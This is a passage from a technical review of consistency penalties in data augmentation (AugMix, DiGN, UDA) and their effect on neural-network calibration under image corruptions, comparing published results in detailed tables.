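Hendrycks and colleagues preferred JS to KL because JS is bounded. They give the logarithm of the number of classes as the limit, but with three predictions JS cannot exceed ln 3, or about 1.10, however many classes there are. The weighted penalty therefore cannot exceed about 13.2. They also found that one augmented copy worked less well than two, and that adding a third helped only marginally.

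### Keeping the test corruptions out of training

AugMix takes its operations from AutoAugment, an earlier method that searches for the combination of augmentations that gives the best accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out a patch of the image) from the set, and added no noise or blur. The removed operations overlap with ImageNet-C's corruptions, which include changes in contrast and brightness. For a fair comparison, they removed the same operations from the AutoAugment baseline.

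Deleting the exact overlaps may not be enough. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, point out that overlaid shifted copies of an image look like a blurred image. They trained networks on all 512 subsets of AugMix's nine operations and measured the distance between each set of augmented images and each test corruption in a trained network's feature space. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the error rate was above 0.6. Translation brought the training images closer to motion blur, and solarise brought them closer to impulse noise, which also scatters bright pixels.

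Mintun and colleagues then built new test sets from corruptions that were as unlike the old ones as possible but about equally hard for a network with standard training. With AugMix's augmentations, the error rate was 11.1% on CIFAR-10-C and 16.0% on the new CIFAR-10 corruptions, against about 27% on both for standard training. The corresponding ImageNet rates were 49.2% and 52.4%, against about 58% for standard training. AugMix therefore kept most of its benefit on the new CIFAR-10 corruptions, while its gain on ImageNet shrank from 8.9 points to 5.3. Much of the remaining ImageNet gain came from a single noise corruption, and on two corruptions that cover the image with sparkles AugMix was no better than standard training. These tests measured error, so they don't show whether AugMix's calibration also depends on how closely its augmentations resemble the benchmark.

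### The cost of three predictions

The penalty needs a prediction for the clean image and for both copies, so each training step runs three forward passes instead of one and backpropagates through all three. Implementations usually put the three versions in one batch, which takes about three times the memory. Umakantha and colleagues had to cut their batches for a ResNet-50 from 512 original images to 200, and used four GPUs instead of two. Matymov, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection*, used the same penalty with the same weight of 12. They halved their batch size, and one pass through ImageNet took about 15 hours on their hardware.

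Making the copies also takes time, because each one needs up to nine operations, which usually run on the CPU while the GPU sits idle. In the documentation for its training software, MosaicML estimates that the augmentation alone multiplies training time by 1.1 to 10, depending on the hardware and the network. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the overhead as limited, which seems optimistic for anyone without a fast CPU.

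Because the penalty adds computation during training, some people use the AugMix images without it. MosaicML's version omits the penalty, as does the AugMix baseline in *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021), which introduces a newer augmentation. A result reported for "AugMix" may therefore come from a network that was never trained for agreement. The penalty adds no computation at deployment, where the network still makes one prediction per image, whereas an ensemble has to run every member.

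### Calibration on CIFAR-10

Hendrycks and colleagues trained four convolutional networks of different designs on CIFAR-10, using the same AugMix settings for all of them. They measured RMS calibration error on the clean test set and on CIFAR-10-C:

| Network | Clean, standard | Clean, AugMix | Corrupted, standard | Corrupted, AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet | 5.4% | 2.2% | 21.2% | 5.2% |
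| DenseNet | 7.5% | 5.0% | 26.7% | 11.7% |
| Wide ResNet | 6.8% | 4.2% | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| ResNeXt | 3.0% | 3.0% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| Mean | 5.7% | 3.6% | 23.0% | 8.5% |

Calibration on corrupted images improved for every network. The error fell by three quarters for the AllConvNet and by half for the ResNeXt, whose calibration on clean images did not improve. The average gap in calibration error between clean and corrupted images shrank from 17.3 points to 4.9, but the error on corrupted images is still more than twice the error on clean ones.

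The comparison also includes other methods, such as CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area each image fills. All figures are averages over the four networks.

| Method | Error rate, clean | Error rate, corrupted | RMS calibration error, clean | RMS calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4% | 29.0% | 5.7% | 23.0% |
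| Cutout | 4.9% | 30.2% | 4.7% | 22.5% |
| CutMix | 5.0% | 30.3% | 4.2% | 19.6% |
| AutoAugment (overlaps removed) | 5.0% | 26.0% | 4.6% | 17.4% |
| Mixup | 5.2% | 23.5% | 13.9% | 11.4% |
| Adversarial training | 17.3% | 27.2% | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 12.5% | 3.6% | 8.5% |

Mixup and adversarial training come closest to AugMix on corrupted images, but both are badly calibrated on clean ones. Mixup is worse calibrated on clean images than on corrupted ones, probably because its blended labels lower confidence everywhere. This helps calibration on images that the network often gets wrong, but makes it underconfident on images that it nearly always gets right. Adversarial training has by far the smallest gap in calibration error between clean and corrupted images, but its error is about 11 or 12 points on both, and it more than triples the error rate on clean images.

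AugMix had the lowest calibration error on corrupted images for each of the four networks, although its lead over Mixup on the DenseNet was only 1.2 points. On clean images, Cutout was slightly better for the Wide ResNet. Each network and method has only one figure, with no spread across repeated training runs, so differences this small may be due to chance. The fall in calibration error from 23.0% to 8.5% is much too large and consistent to be due to chance.

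It is less clear how AugMix improved calibration. On corrupted images, it reduced the error rate by 16.5 points and calibration error by 14.5 points. An overconfident network becomes better calibrated if it gets more answers right at the same confidence, so the gain in accuracy could in principle account for the whole improvement in calibration.

The averages are consistent with AugMix either raising or lowering mean confidence on corrupted images. Mean confidence can differ from accuracy by at most the RMS calibration error, so it was at most 94% with standard training (71% accuracy plus 23 points) and between 79% and 96% with AugMix. Adversarial training raised accuracy by less than 2 points, so most of its improvement in calibration probably came from lower confidence.

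Higher accuracy doesn't explain the better calibration on clean images. The error rate fell only from 5.4% to 5.1%, while calibration error fell from 5.7% to 3.6%, so AugMix must have changed the predicted probabilities themselves. It probably lowered the network's confidence, since the AugMix network that Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis tested on clean CIFAR-10 had no measurable overconfidence. A JS penalty without a stop-gradient should lower confidence, but training on harder images could too.

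### Results on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 180 epochs, or passes through the training set. Their main measure was mean corruption error (mCE). To compute it, they divided the network's total error over the five severities of each corruption type by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, then averaged the ratios over the 15 types. An mCE of 100% means as many errors as AlexNet, so mCE is not an error rate.

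AugMix lowered mCE from 80.6% to 68.4%, and the error rate on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. The next best method, AutoAugment without the overlapping operations, reached an mCE of 72.7%. (The 65.3% that Matymov and colleagues quote for AugMix is for the trained network released with the code.) Results improved on all 15 types of corruption, most of all on contrast (from 79% to 58%) and motion blur (from 84% to 66%). This fits the argument of Mintun and colleagues about resemblance, since autocontrast and equalise, which stayed in the set of operations, both alter contrast, and overlaid translations look like motion blur. However, the three kinds of noise also improved by 14 or 15 points each, and solarise resembles only one of them.

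A separate benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures agreement more directly. It consists of short videos in which an image gradually changes, for example by getting brighter, and counts how often the predicted class flips between neighbouring frames. AugMix lowered the flip rate, expressed as a percentage of AlexNet's, from 57.2% to 37.4%. On the CIFAR-10 version, it lowered the average chance of a flip from 4.3% to 1.6%. These results suggest that the stability carries over from training images to new ones. But the flip rate ignores confidence. A network whose confidence swings between 51% and 99% from frame to frame has a flip rate of zero if its top class stays the same.

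Hendrycks and colleagues also plotted calibration on ImageNet-C against corruption severity. With AugMix, RMS calibration error stayed nearly flat from clean images to the most severe corruptions, even as classification error kept rising. The pattern was clearest when they combined AugMix with an ensemble. Calibration can hold steady while accuracy falls only if confidence falls at about the same pace.

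The penalty trains a network to make the same predictions on clean and augmented images. If its predictions also stayed the same on corrupted images, it would be equally confident at every severity. These networks, however, seem to respond differently enough to clean and heavily corrupted images that their confidence drops when it should. This is partly due to ensembling, since ensembles without AugMix had already done best in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues.

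A more recent result on ImageNet-C favors Mixup over AugMix for calibration. Matymov and colleagues gave a pretrained ResNet-50 a Bayesian last layer (one that treats its weights as uncertain) and trained it for about ten more epochs with different augmentations. Error rates on ImageNet-C were almost the same with AugMix and Mixup, at 61.5% and 61.7%, but ECE was 15.6% with AugMix and 6.2% with Mixup. On clean images, ECE was 8.4% with AugMix and 4.3% with Mixup. On CIFAR-10, AugMix had been the better calibrated of the two on both clean and corrupted images.

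This fine-tuning run was much shorter than the original's 180 epochs, and it is unclear from the comparison whether the AugMix network had the JS penalty, so the result is only weak evidence against the penalty. It does suggest that AugMix's good calibration depends on how the network is trained, and that fine-tuning an existing network on AugMix images for a few epochs can't be relied on to produce it.

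### The component ablation

To see which parts of AugMix were doing the work, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet with different combinations of them and measured the error rate on corrupted images:

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| Random augmentations, unmixed | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| Random augmentations, unmixed, with JS penalty | 14.7% | 40.8% |
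| Mixed augmentations | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Mixed augmentations with JS penalty (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

The penalty helped in all four comparisons, by 1.9 to 3.9 points, but most of the improvement came from the mixed augmentations. They account for 13.8 of the 15.7 points between standard training and full AugMix on CIFAR-10-C, and 13.5 of 17.4 on CIFAR-100-C, so the penalty's share was larger on the harder task. Adding Mixup to AugMix raised the CIFAR-10-C error from 11.2% to 13.3%, so more mixing does not always help.

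Even these differences cannot be attributed to the penalty alone. AugMix's supervised loss uses only the clean image, so without the penalty the augmented images would have no effect on training. The versions trained without the penalty must therefore apply the supervised loss to the augmented images, as plain augmentation does. Adding the penalty also moves the supervised loss back to the clean image and triples the number of images in each step, and either change could affect the result. The benefit may also depend on the network. Umakantha and colleagues found that the JS penalty improved a vision transformer's accuracy with every augmentation they tried, but had mixed effects on a ResNet-50.

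A more basic limitation is that the ablation measured only error, not calibration. Full AugMix reduced the same Wide ResNet design's RMS calibration error on CIFAR-10-C from 27.6% to 8.7%, but there are no calibration figures for the three versions in between. The penalty might have produced much of that fall by reducing overconfidence, or almost none of it if the augmented images had already made the network accurate enough to match its confidence. There is some evidence for the second possibility. When Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues trained with AugMix images and no penalty, RMS calibration error in their CIFAR-10 test still fell from 22.7% to 9.4%.

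## How much of the image gain comes from the penalty itself

Isolating the penalty's effect requires training two networks on the same altered images, one with the penalty and one without, and measuring the calibration of both. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis came closest to doing this. Their method, DiGN, penalises the KL divergence between a network's predictions for a clean image and for noisy copies of it. They also trained a version with the noise but no penalty.

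### The same noise with and without the penalty

DiGN makes three copies of each training image by adding Gaussian noise to every pixel. It draws the noise strength at random each time, so the network can't adapt to a single noise level. The loss is cross-entropy on the clean image plus λ times the average KL(clean‖noisy). The weight λ is 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on CIFAR-100, whereas AugMix's weight of 12 on JS corresponds to a weight of roughly 3 on KL.

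The comparison network learns the labels directly from noisy images, without the penalty. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis trained ResNet-18 networks both ways and tested them on impulse, shot and speckle noise, leaving out the benchmark's Gaussian noise because DiGN trains on it. The figures are RMS calibration errors, averaged over three training runs. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images.

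| Test images | Standard training | Noise, no penalty | Noise with penalty (DiGN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 5.5% | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10, noisy | 30.4% | 7.1% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 8.5% | 11.9% | 6.5% |
| CIFAR-100, noisy | 34.1% | 12.3% | 9.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, clean | 10.3% | 10.6% | 9.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, noisy | 28.9% | 16.2% | 15.5% |

On both CIFAR sets, the version with the penalty was better calibrated on clean and noisy images, by clearly more than the spread between runs. On Tiny-ImageNet, the differences were within that spread. Most of the improvement on noisy images came from training on noise, which without the penalty gave 23.3 of DiGN's 24.8 points of improvement on CIFAR-10 and 21.8 of its 25.1 points on CIFAR-100.

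Even the remaining 1.5 and 3.3 points may not come from the penalty, because the two versions also differ in where they apply the supervised loss. The comparison network applies it to noisy images, and DiGN applies it to clean ones. A network trained on labeled clean images should do better on clean images, with or without a penalty. This probably explains a good part of the largest difference in the table, the fall from 11.9% to 6.5% on clean CIFAR-100. On noisy images, DiGN is at a disadvantage because it is never trained on labeled noisy images, so the penalty's own effect there could be larger than the table shows. A fairer test would apply the supervised loss to both clean and noisy images in both networks, and add the penalty to only one.

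### Better accuracy or lower confidence?

AugMix's original results left open whether calibration improved because confidence fell or because accuracy rose. The same experiment gives a rough answer. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. The overconfidence errors that Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis report are about as large as one would expect if nearly every bin were overconfident, so accuracy plus ECE should be a decent estimate of mean confidence.

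| Test images | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, DiGN | Estimated confidence, no penalty | Estimated confidence, DiGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 91.6% | 93.6% | 95.8% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-10, noisy | 89.9% | 90.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 67.8% | 72.8% | 78.1% | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-100, noisy | 65.5% | 68.4% | 76.3% | 76.2% |

Confidence hardly differed between the two versions, apart from a small rise on clean CIFAR-10. DiGN was better calibrated because it was more accurate at about the same confidence.

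Compared with standard training, DiGN raised confidence on noisy CIFAR-100 images from about 62% to 76%. Accuracy rose much more, from 31% to 68%, which closed most of the gap between confidence and accuracy. In the blurred dog example from the first section, this would mean that the network mostly got better at recognising the dog and did not become less confident in its answer. This helps when the network can learn to recognise corrupted images, but it offers little protection against corruptions that still prevent recognition.

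Two choices in the experiment make the figures somewhat optimistic. In each run, Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis kept the version of the network with the highest accuracy on the clean test set and reported results on that same set. Because confidence is nearly constant, a lucky gain in accuracy also lowers the calibration error. They did this for every method, so it shouldn't favour DiGN in particular. But they also chose DiGN's penalty weight and noise range for high accuracy on the noise corruptions, and this could favour DiGN.

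Shot and speckle noise also look much like the Gaussian noise in training. DiGN's gain over standard training was smaller across all the benchmark's corruptions except Gaussian noise, with RMS calibration error falling from 17.1% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 20.1% to 10.1% on CIFAR-100. There is no figure for the version without the penalty. The gain was smaller still on larger images. In a test on ten ImageNet classes at 224 by 224 pixels, the error fell from 37.7% to 32.4% on noise. On all corruptions it fell from 39.1% to 37.8%, a drop within the spread between runs.

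### KL against JS

Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis also replaced DiGN's KL penalty with a JS penalty and tested two networks on each CIFAR dataset. On noisy images, KL gave lower calibration error in all four tests, by 1.2 to 3.0 points. On clean images the results were closer, and JS gave lower error in one of the four tests, with a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 (4.6% against 6.1%).

Replacing KL with JS lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images from 90.9% to 89.3%. This may be because KL(clean‖corrupted) penalizes a confident mistake much more heavily than JS does. It may also be because JS is about a quarter the size of KL when two predictions are close, so the same weight gives a weaker penalty. The accuracy figures fit the second explanation fairly well, since cutting the KL weight to a quarter in a separate test with one noisy copy per image lowered accuracy from 90.2% to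 89.1%. Unless someone tunes the weight separately for each divergence, the comparison is weak evidence that KL is the better choice.

### Results vary between networks

How much a penalty helps depends heavily on the network. The next table gives RMS calibration error over all corruptions except Gaussian noise, for the three networks that Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis trained. The last column is for DiGN with AugMix's JS penalty added to its loss.

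| Test set and network | Standard | AugMix | DiGN | DiGN and AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-18 | 17.1% | 3.1% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10-C, DenseNet-121 | 20.7% | 2.5% | 10.6% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10-C, Wide-ResNet-18 | 16.1% | 5.1% | 8.1% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-100-C, ResNet-18 | 20.1% | 9.8% | 10.1% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-100-C, DenseNet-121 | 28.6% | 2.7% | 19.2% | 5.5% |
| CIFAR-100-C, Wide-ResNet-18 | 11.7% | 10.1% | 4.7% | 4.6% |

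On CIFAR-100-C, AugMix removed nine tenths of the DenseNet's calibration error but reduced the Wide-ResNet's by only 1.6 points. It raised the Wide-ResNet's accuracy on corrupted images from 55.1% to 65.9%, so if that network stayed overconfident, its confidence must have risen nearly as much. The DenseNet's calibration error fell by much more than its accuracy rose, so its confidence probably fell. The augmentations and penalty weight were the same for both networks, so results on one network don't reliably predict results on another.

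DiGN also had mixed effects on clean images. On CIFAR-100, calibration error rose from 12.6% to 13.8% for the DenseNet and from 5.2% to 6.1% for the Wide-ResNet, but fell for the ResNet-18. The DenseNet's increase was smaller than the variation between its standard runs, whereas the Wide-ResNet's standard runs varied little. On CIFAR-10, calibration error fell slightly for all three networks.

Combining the methods helped most where AugMix alone left a high error. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis report an improvement over AugMix of 1.5 to 5.5 points, but that range covers only the Wide-ResNet. With the DenseNet, the combination was no better than AugMix on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and worse on CIFAR-100, where the error on clean images also rose from 4.6% to 9.4%. The combination adds new images as well as a second penalty, so comparing it with AugMix doesn't isolate the penalty's effect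 either.

Results for the same method also vary widely between papers. For AugMix on clean CIFAR-100 images, Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis measured an ECE of 2.1% with a ResNet-18, while *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) reports 10.9% and 11.7% for two networks. One possible explanation is that some implementations of AugMix leave out the penalty. Temperature scaling reduced the two higher figures to 2.5% and 2.1%, so at least on clean images, a low-compute correction after training did about as well as the ResNet-18.

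### Hard copies and underconfidence

DiGN's penalty is weak, and its corrupted copies are usually still recognizable. With a stronger penalty on copies that are harder to recognize, networks become underconfident for the reasons given earlier, most clearly in AugMax and TRADES.

*AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) keeps AugMix's random operations but searches for the mixing proportions that make the copy hardest for the network to classify. It splits the supervised loss equally between the clean image and this hard copy, and applies the JS penalty to the predictions for those two images and an ordinary AugMix copy.

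TRADES adds a KL penalty to the label loss on the clean image. It computes the penalty on the tiny pixel change that moves the prediction furthest.

Both methods were underconfident on clean CIFAR-10. TRADES was right on 83.8% of the images with a mean confidence of only about 67%. The picture changes on noisy images and on CIFAR-100. These are ECEs from the same ResNet-18 experiments by Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis:

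| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, noisy | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 2.9% | 1.7% | 4.4% | 6.2% |
| TRADES | 16.7% | 14.8% | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| AugMix | 1.0% | 4.8% | 2.1% | 15.7% |
| AugMax | 8.7% | 3.2% | 15.3% | 8.3% |
| DiGN | 3.1% | 3.9% | 5.4% | 7.8% |

AugMax's calibration improved on noisy images because noise lowered its accuracy more than its confidence. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 11.8 points and mean confidence by about 6, which removed most of the underconfidence. This improvement was luck, and the network is still badly calibrated on the clean images it will probably see most often.

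TRADES was 16.7 points underconfident on clean CIFAR-10, but on noisy CIFAR-100 images it had the best calibration of the nine methods compared. However, it classified only 50.8% of those images correctly, against 68.4% for DiGN. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, the best-calibrated method was adversarial training, which has no agreement penalty. Its accuracy was also low, at 79.3% against DiGN's 90.9%. So a network doesn't need an agreement penalty to be well calibrated under corruption, and most people wouldn't want to use the methods with the lowest ECE here because they are much less accurate than DiGN.

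### AugMix images without the penalty

AugMix lacks this ablation, so the closest substitute is to compare separate studies. In *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, Stickland and Murray (2020) trained networks on AugMix images but left out the JS penalty because it complicates training and multiplies the batch size. With AugMix images alone, the ResNeXt design from the original AugMix experiments had its RMS calibration error on CIFAR-10-C fall from 15.4% to 7.1%, a drop of 54%. In the original experiments, full AugMix lowered the error from 16.4% to 8.3%, a drop of 49%. The two studies bin their predictions differently, so the error levels aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign that the penalty improved calibration further on this network.

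The images alone did less well on CIFAR-100-C, the harder task. They raised the ResNeXt's accuracy from 49.9% to 62.2%, but ECE fell only from 19.9% to 15.7%. If the network was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence rose by about 8 points. In that case, a penalty that lowered confidence could have reduced ECE further.

Other image methods do well without any penalty. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues trained with plain cross-entropy on PixMix images, which blend photographs with fractals and similar patterns, and got lower calibration error on the CIFAR sets than with any other method they tried. Their AugMix baseline also lacked the penalty, so the result shows how much the choice of images matters but does not test the penalty. *Puzzle Mix* (2020) compares against AugMix with its penalty. Mixing pairs of AugMix images by a more elaborate method, with no penalty, gave 4.0 points lower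 error on clean CIFAR-100 and 2.3 points lower on CIFAR-100-C than AugMix with its penalty. Like the original ablation, this comparison measured error, not calibration.

### AugMix in ensembles

Ensembles provide a second comparison between studies, and also show when the penalty's effect on confidence becomes a problem. Wen and colleagues mostly used BatchEnsemble, a cheap kind of ensemble whose four members share nearly all their weights. Each member rescales the shared weights with its own small set of numbers, and the ensemble averages the four predictions. They trained Wide ResNets and measured ECE:

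| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | 1.8% | 12.9% | 2.8% | 19.1% |
| BatchEnsemble with Mixup | 6.4% | 9.3% | 9.7% | 8.8% |
| BatchEnsemble with AugMix | 1.0% | 2.6% | 3.0% | 7.1% |

AugMix greatly improved calibration on corrupted images and hardly changed it on clean ones. Mixup also helped on corrupted images but more than tripled the error on clean ones. Wen and colleagues trace the difference to the labels. When the members of an ensemble disagree, averaging their predictions lowers confidence. Suppose each member is 95% confident, the average is 91%, and the ensemble is right 92% of the time. Averaging has then corrected the members' overconfidence. But if soft labels such as Mixup's have already lowered each member's confidence to 90%, averaging might lower it further to 86%, leaving the ensemble 6 points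 underconfident. Label smoothing had the same effect in their tests. AugMix's copies keep the original label, so the labels themselves don't lower confidence.

To avoid this problem, Wen and colleagues applied Mixup only to classes on which the ensemble was currently overconfident, such as cats and dogs, and not to easy classes such as cars. Combined with AugMix, this gave an ECE of 0.45% on clean CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on CIFAR-10-C.

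The label-based explanation leaves out the penalty, which can also lower confidence. Wen and colleagues saw no underconfidence when they combined AugMix with BatchEnsemble. But in ordinary ensembles of four separately trained networks, AugMix raised ECE on clean CIFAR-100 from 2.1% to 5.1%, although it lowered ECE on CIFAR-100-C from 13.8% to 6.7%. Underconfidence is the most likely cause of the increase on clean images, because separately trained networks disagree more than BatchEnsemble members do, so averaging their predictions lowers confidence further.

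Stickland and Murray trained BatchEnsembles too, again on AugMix images without the penalty. Their ensembles started from almost the same ECE on corrupted images as those of Wen and colleagues, which makes the two studies easier to compare:

| Study | JS penalty | CIFAR-10-C, before and after AugMix | CIFAR-100-C, before and after AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickland and Murray | No | 13.2% to 4.4% | 19.9% to 10.7% |
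| Wen and colleagues | Yes | 12.9% to 2.6% | 19.1% to 7.1% |

With the penalty, ECE fell by an extra 1.5 points on CIFAR-10-C and 2.8 points on CIFAR-100-C. In the DiGN experiment, ECE on noisy images was 1.1 and 3.0 points lower with the penalty than without it. The similarity could easily be a coincidence, since the ensembles used different networks and DiGN's augmentation and penalty are very different from AugMix's. Still, both comparisons suggest that the penalty lowers ECE by 1 to 3 points, on top of a much larger reduction from the altered images.

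### Pretrained networks

Most of these experiments trained small networks from scratch, while current practice is usually to fine-tune a large pretrained one. Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet with two extra loss terms. One is KL(clean‖altered) for copies with mild noise and blur, with a weight of 0.5. The other, a margin penalty, asks for a minimum gap between the score of the correct class and that of its closest rival. Khazem tested the terms separately on clean CIFAR-100 images with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network:

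| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 75.5% | 19.3% |
| With the margin penalty | 75.9% | 16.5% |
| With the KL penalty | 76.2% | 14.3% |
| With both | 77.7% | 12.6% |

The KL penalty lowered ECE by 5.0 points but raised accuracy by only 0.7, so most of the improvement must have come from lower confidence. In the DiGN experiment, the improvement came from higher accuracy. However, Khazem's baseline wasn't trained on any noisy or blurred images, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the augmentation. Khazem also reports the same average margins for ConvNeXt-Tiny and a ResNet-50, which suggests a copying error and is a reason for some caution about the other numbers.

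Temperature scaling again removed most of the difference. For the ResNet-50 on clean CIFAR-100, it reduced ECE from 24.6% to 3.4% with cross-entropy and from 3.1% to 2.7% with both extra terms. Someone who cares only about clean images could fit a temperature and skip the penalty, which roughly doubled training time. The case for the penalty therefore depends on calibration on corrupted images, where a single temperature works less well, but Khazem measured only accuracy on those.

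Evidence on vision transformers is more limited. Khazem trained two, but the ECE figures are for convolutional networks. Umakantha and colleagues found that the JS penalty made a vision transformer more accurate, but their comparison has the same confound as DiGN's. The supervised loss used original images when the penalty was applied and augmented images when it was not.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) tests augmentation without a divergence penalty. Fine-tuning a pretrained transformer on noisy or blurred images raised its confidence in the correct class on similar corruptions, left its accuracy on clean images nearly unchanged, and did not help with other families of corruption. Adding a divergence penalty might spread the benefit more widely, as stability training did for older networks.

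Whether a pretrained network needs lower confidence depends on how it is used. Hekler and colleagues found that ConvNeXt was underconfident on ImageNet, even under severe corruption. Khazem's smaller ConvNeXt, after ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, was almost certainly overconfident, because its NLL of 2.1 is far too high for an underconfident network with 75.5% accuracy. The same penalty could therefore help after fine-tuning on a small dataset and do harm on ImageNet, so it makes sense to check whether the network is overconfident or underconfident before adding it.

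## Unsupervised data augmentation: the clean prediction as a fixed target

Unsupervised data augmentation (UDA) uses agreement to learn from unlabelled examples, whereas AugMix and DiGN train only on labelled images. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019) introduced UDA for text and images. The method uses the model's own prediction on the clean input in place of the missing label.

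### One training step

Each step combines a small batch of labelled examples with a larger batch of unlabelled ones (64 and 448 on CIFAR-10). The program then does four things:

1. It computes the cross-entropy on the labelled examples, as in ordinary training.
2. It runs the model on each clean unlabelled example u and stores the prediction as a constant, which is the stop-gradient.
3. It makes a corrupted copy u′ and runs the model on that.
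4. It adds the two losses and updates the parameters.

loss = −ln p(y | x) + λ · KL(p_fixed(u) ‖ p(u′))

Here x is an example with label y, and p_fixed(u) is the stored prediction. Xie and colleagues write the second term as the equivalent cross-entropy. The penalty weight is 1 in most of their experiments and 20 on ImageNet with a tenth of the labels.

They also give an idealised argument for why a few labels can be enough. They link every example to all the altered copies that could be made from it, and link those to their own copies. If no alteration ever changes a label, all the examples in a linked group share one label, so a single labelled example gives the label for the whole group. With ten groups of equal size and 20 labels placed at random, the chance that a new example's group has no label is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. More varied alterations merge the groups, so the model needs fewer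 labels. The argument covers which class the model should choose, but not how confident it should be.

### The corrupted copies

For most text tasks, UDA rewords each example by back-translation. One model translates the English text into French, and another translates it back. A temperature setting controls how random the word choice is. At 0 the paraphrases are accurate but identical to one another, and at 1 they are varied but barely readable. Temperatures of 0.7 to 0.9 worked best.

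Back-translation can lose the keywords that identify a text's topic. For topic classification, UDA instead replaces words according to their TF-IDF score, which is high for words that are frequent in one text but rare in the whole collection. UDA is most likely to replace words with low scores, and it replaces them with other uninformative words. At the chosen setting, it replaces up to 70% of the words on average.

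For images, UDA uses RandAugment, which picks two operations at random from a list of 15 and applies each with probability one half. The list includes the contrast and brightness changes that AugMix leaves out, so ImageNet-C would be a less demanding test of UDA than of AugMix. The clean images also get a random crop and flip, as the labelled images do.

### What the added devices do to confidence

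UDA adds three devices to the basic loss, and each of them affects confidence.

Sharpening makes the target more confident than the prediction it comes from. It works like temperature scaling with a temperature τ below 1, which raises the odds between any two classes to the power 1/τ. Xie and colleagues used τ = 0.4 for images. Suppose the model assigns a clean photograph a probability of 85% for dog and 15% for wolf. The odds are 5.67 to 1, and 5.67 to the power 2.5 is about 76, so the target becomes 98.7% dog. Its entropy falls from 0.42 to 0.07 nats. If the model was well calibrated at 85%, the penalty trains it to be almost 14 points overconfident on the corrupted copy.

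The next table uses the earlier gradient formula for KL(clean‖corrupted) to show how strongly each kind of target pulls on the corrupted copy's prediction. A hard label assigns 100% probability to the top class, as sharpening does in the limit as τ approaches zero.

| Target | Probability of "dog" | Pull when the copy is at 60% | Pull when the copy is at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prediction | 85% | 0.25 | 0 |
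| Sharpened, τ = 0.4 | 98.7% | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Hard label | 100% | 0.40 | 0.15 |

With an unsharpened target, the consistency loss stops changing the model once the clean and corrupted predictions agree. Sharpening the target makes the loss keep raising confidence past that point, nearly as strongly as a hard label would. Confidence on the clean input will probably rise too, because both predictions depend on the same parameters, and this would make the next sharpened target even more confident.

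Confidence masking drops an unlabelled example from the loss if the model's top probability on the clean version is below a threshold, which Xie and colleagues set at 80% for CIFAR-10 and 50% for ImageNet. This is meant to avoid training on guesses, but it leaves only confident targets, so the model is never trained to give an uncertain prediction on an unlabelled example. Masking also depends only on the clean version. If the clean photograph passes the threshold, its altered copy gets the same confident target, however badly the alteration has damaged it.

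Training signal annealing works in the other direction, by keeping the model from growing ever more confident on the few labelled examples it already fits. It leaves a labelled example out of the loss while the model gives the correct class more than a certain probability. That limit starts at 1/K for K classes and rises to 1 by the end of training, when it no longer excludes any examples. On the slowest schedule, meant for very small labelled sets, the limit for two classes is 54% halfway through training and 80% after nine tenths of it. This schedule therefore holds confidence down for most of the run, but only on labelled examples.

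Annealing can greatly improve accuracy. On Yelp-5, where models predict a review's star rating, a model trained with UDA on 2,500 labels had an error rate of 50.8% without annealing and 41.4% with the slowest schedule. A model trained without UDA also had an error rate of 50.8%, so the agreement loss seems to have helped on this task only when annealing kept the model from overfitting its labels.

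### Results in 2019

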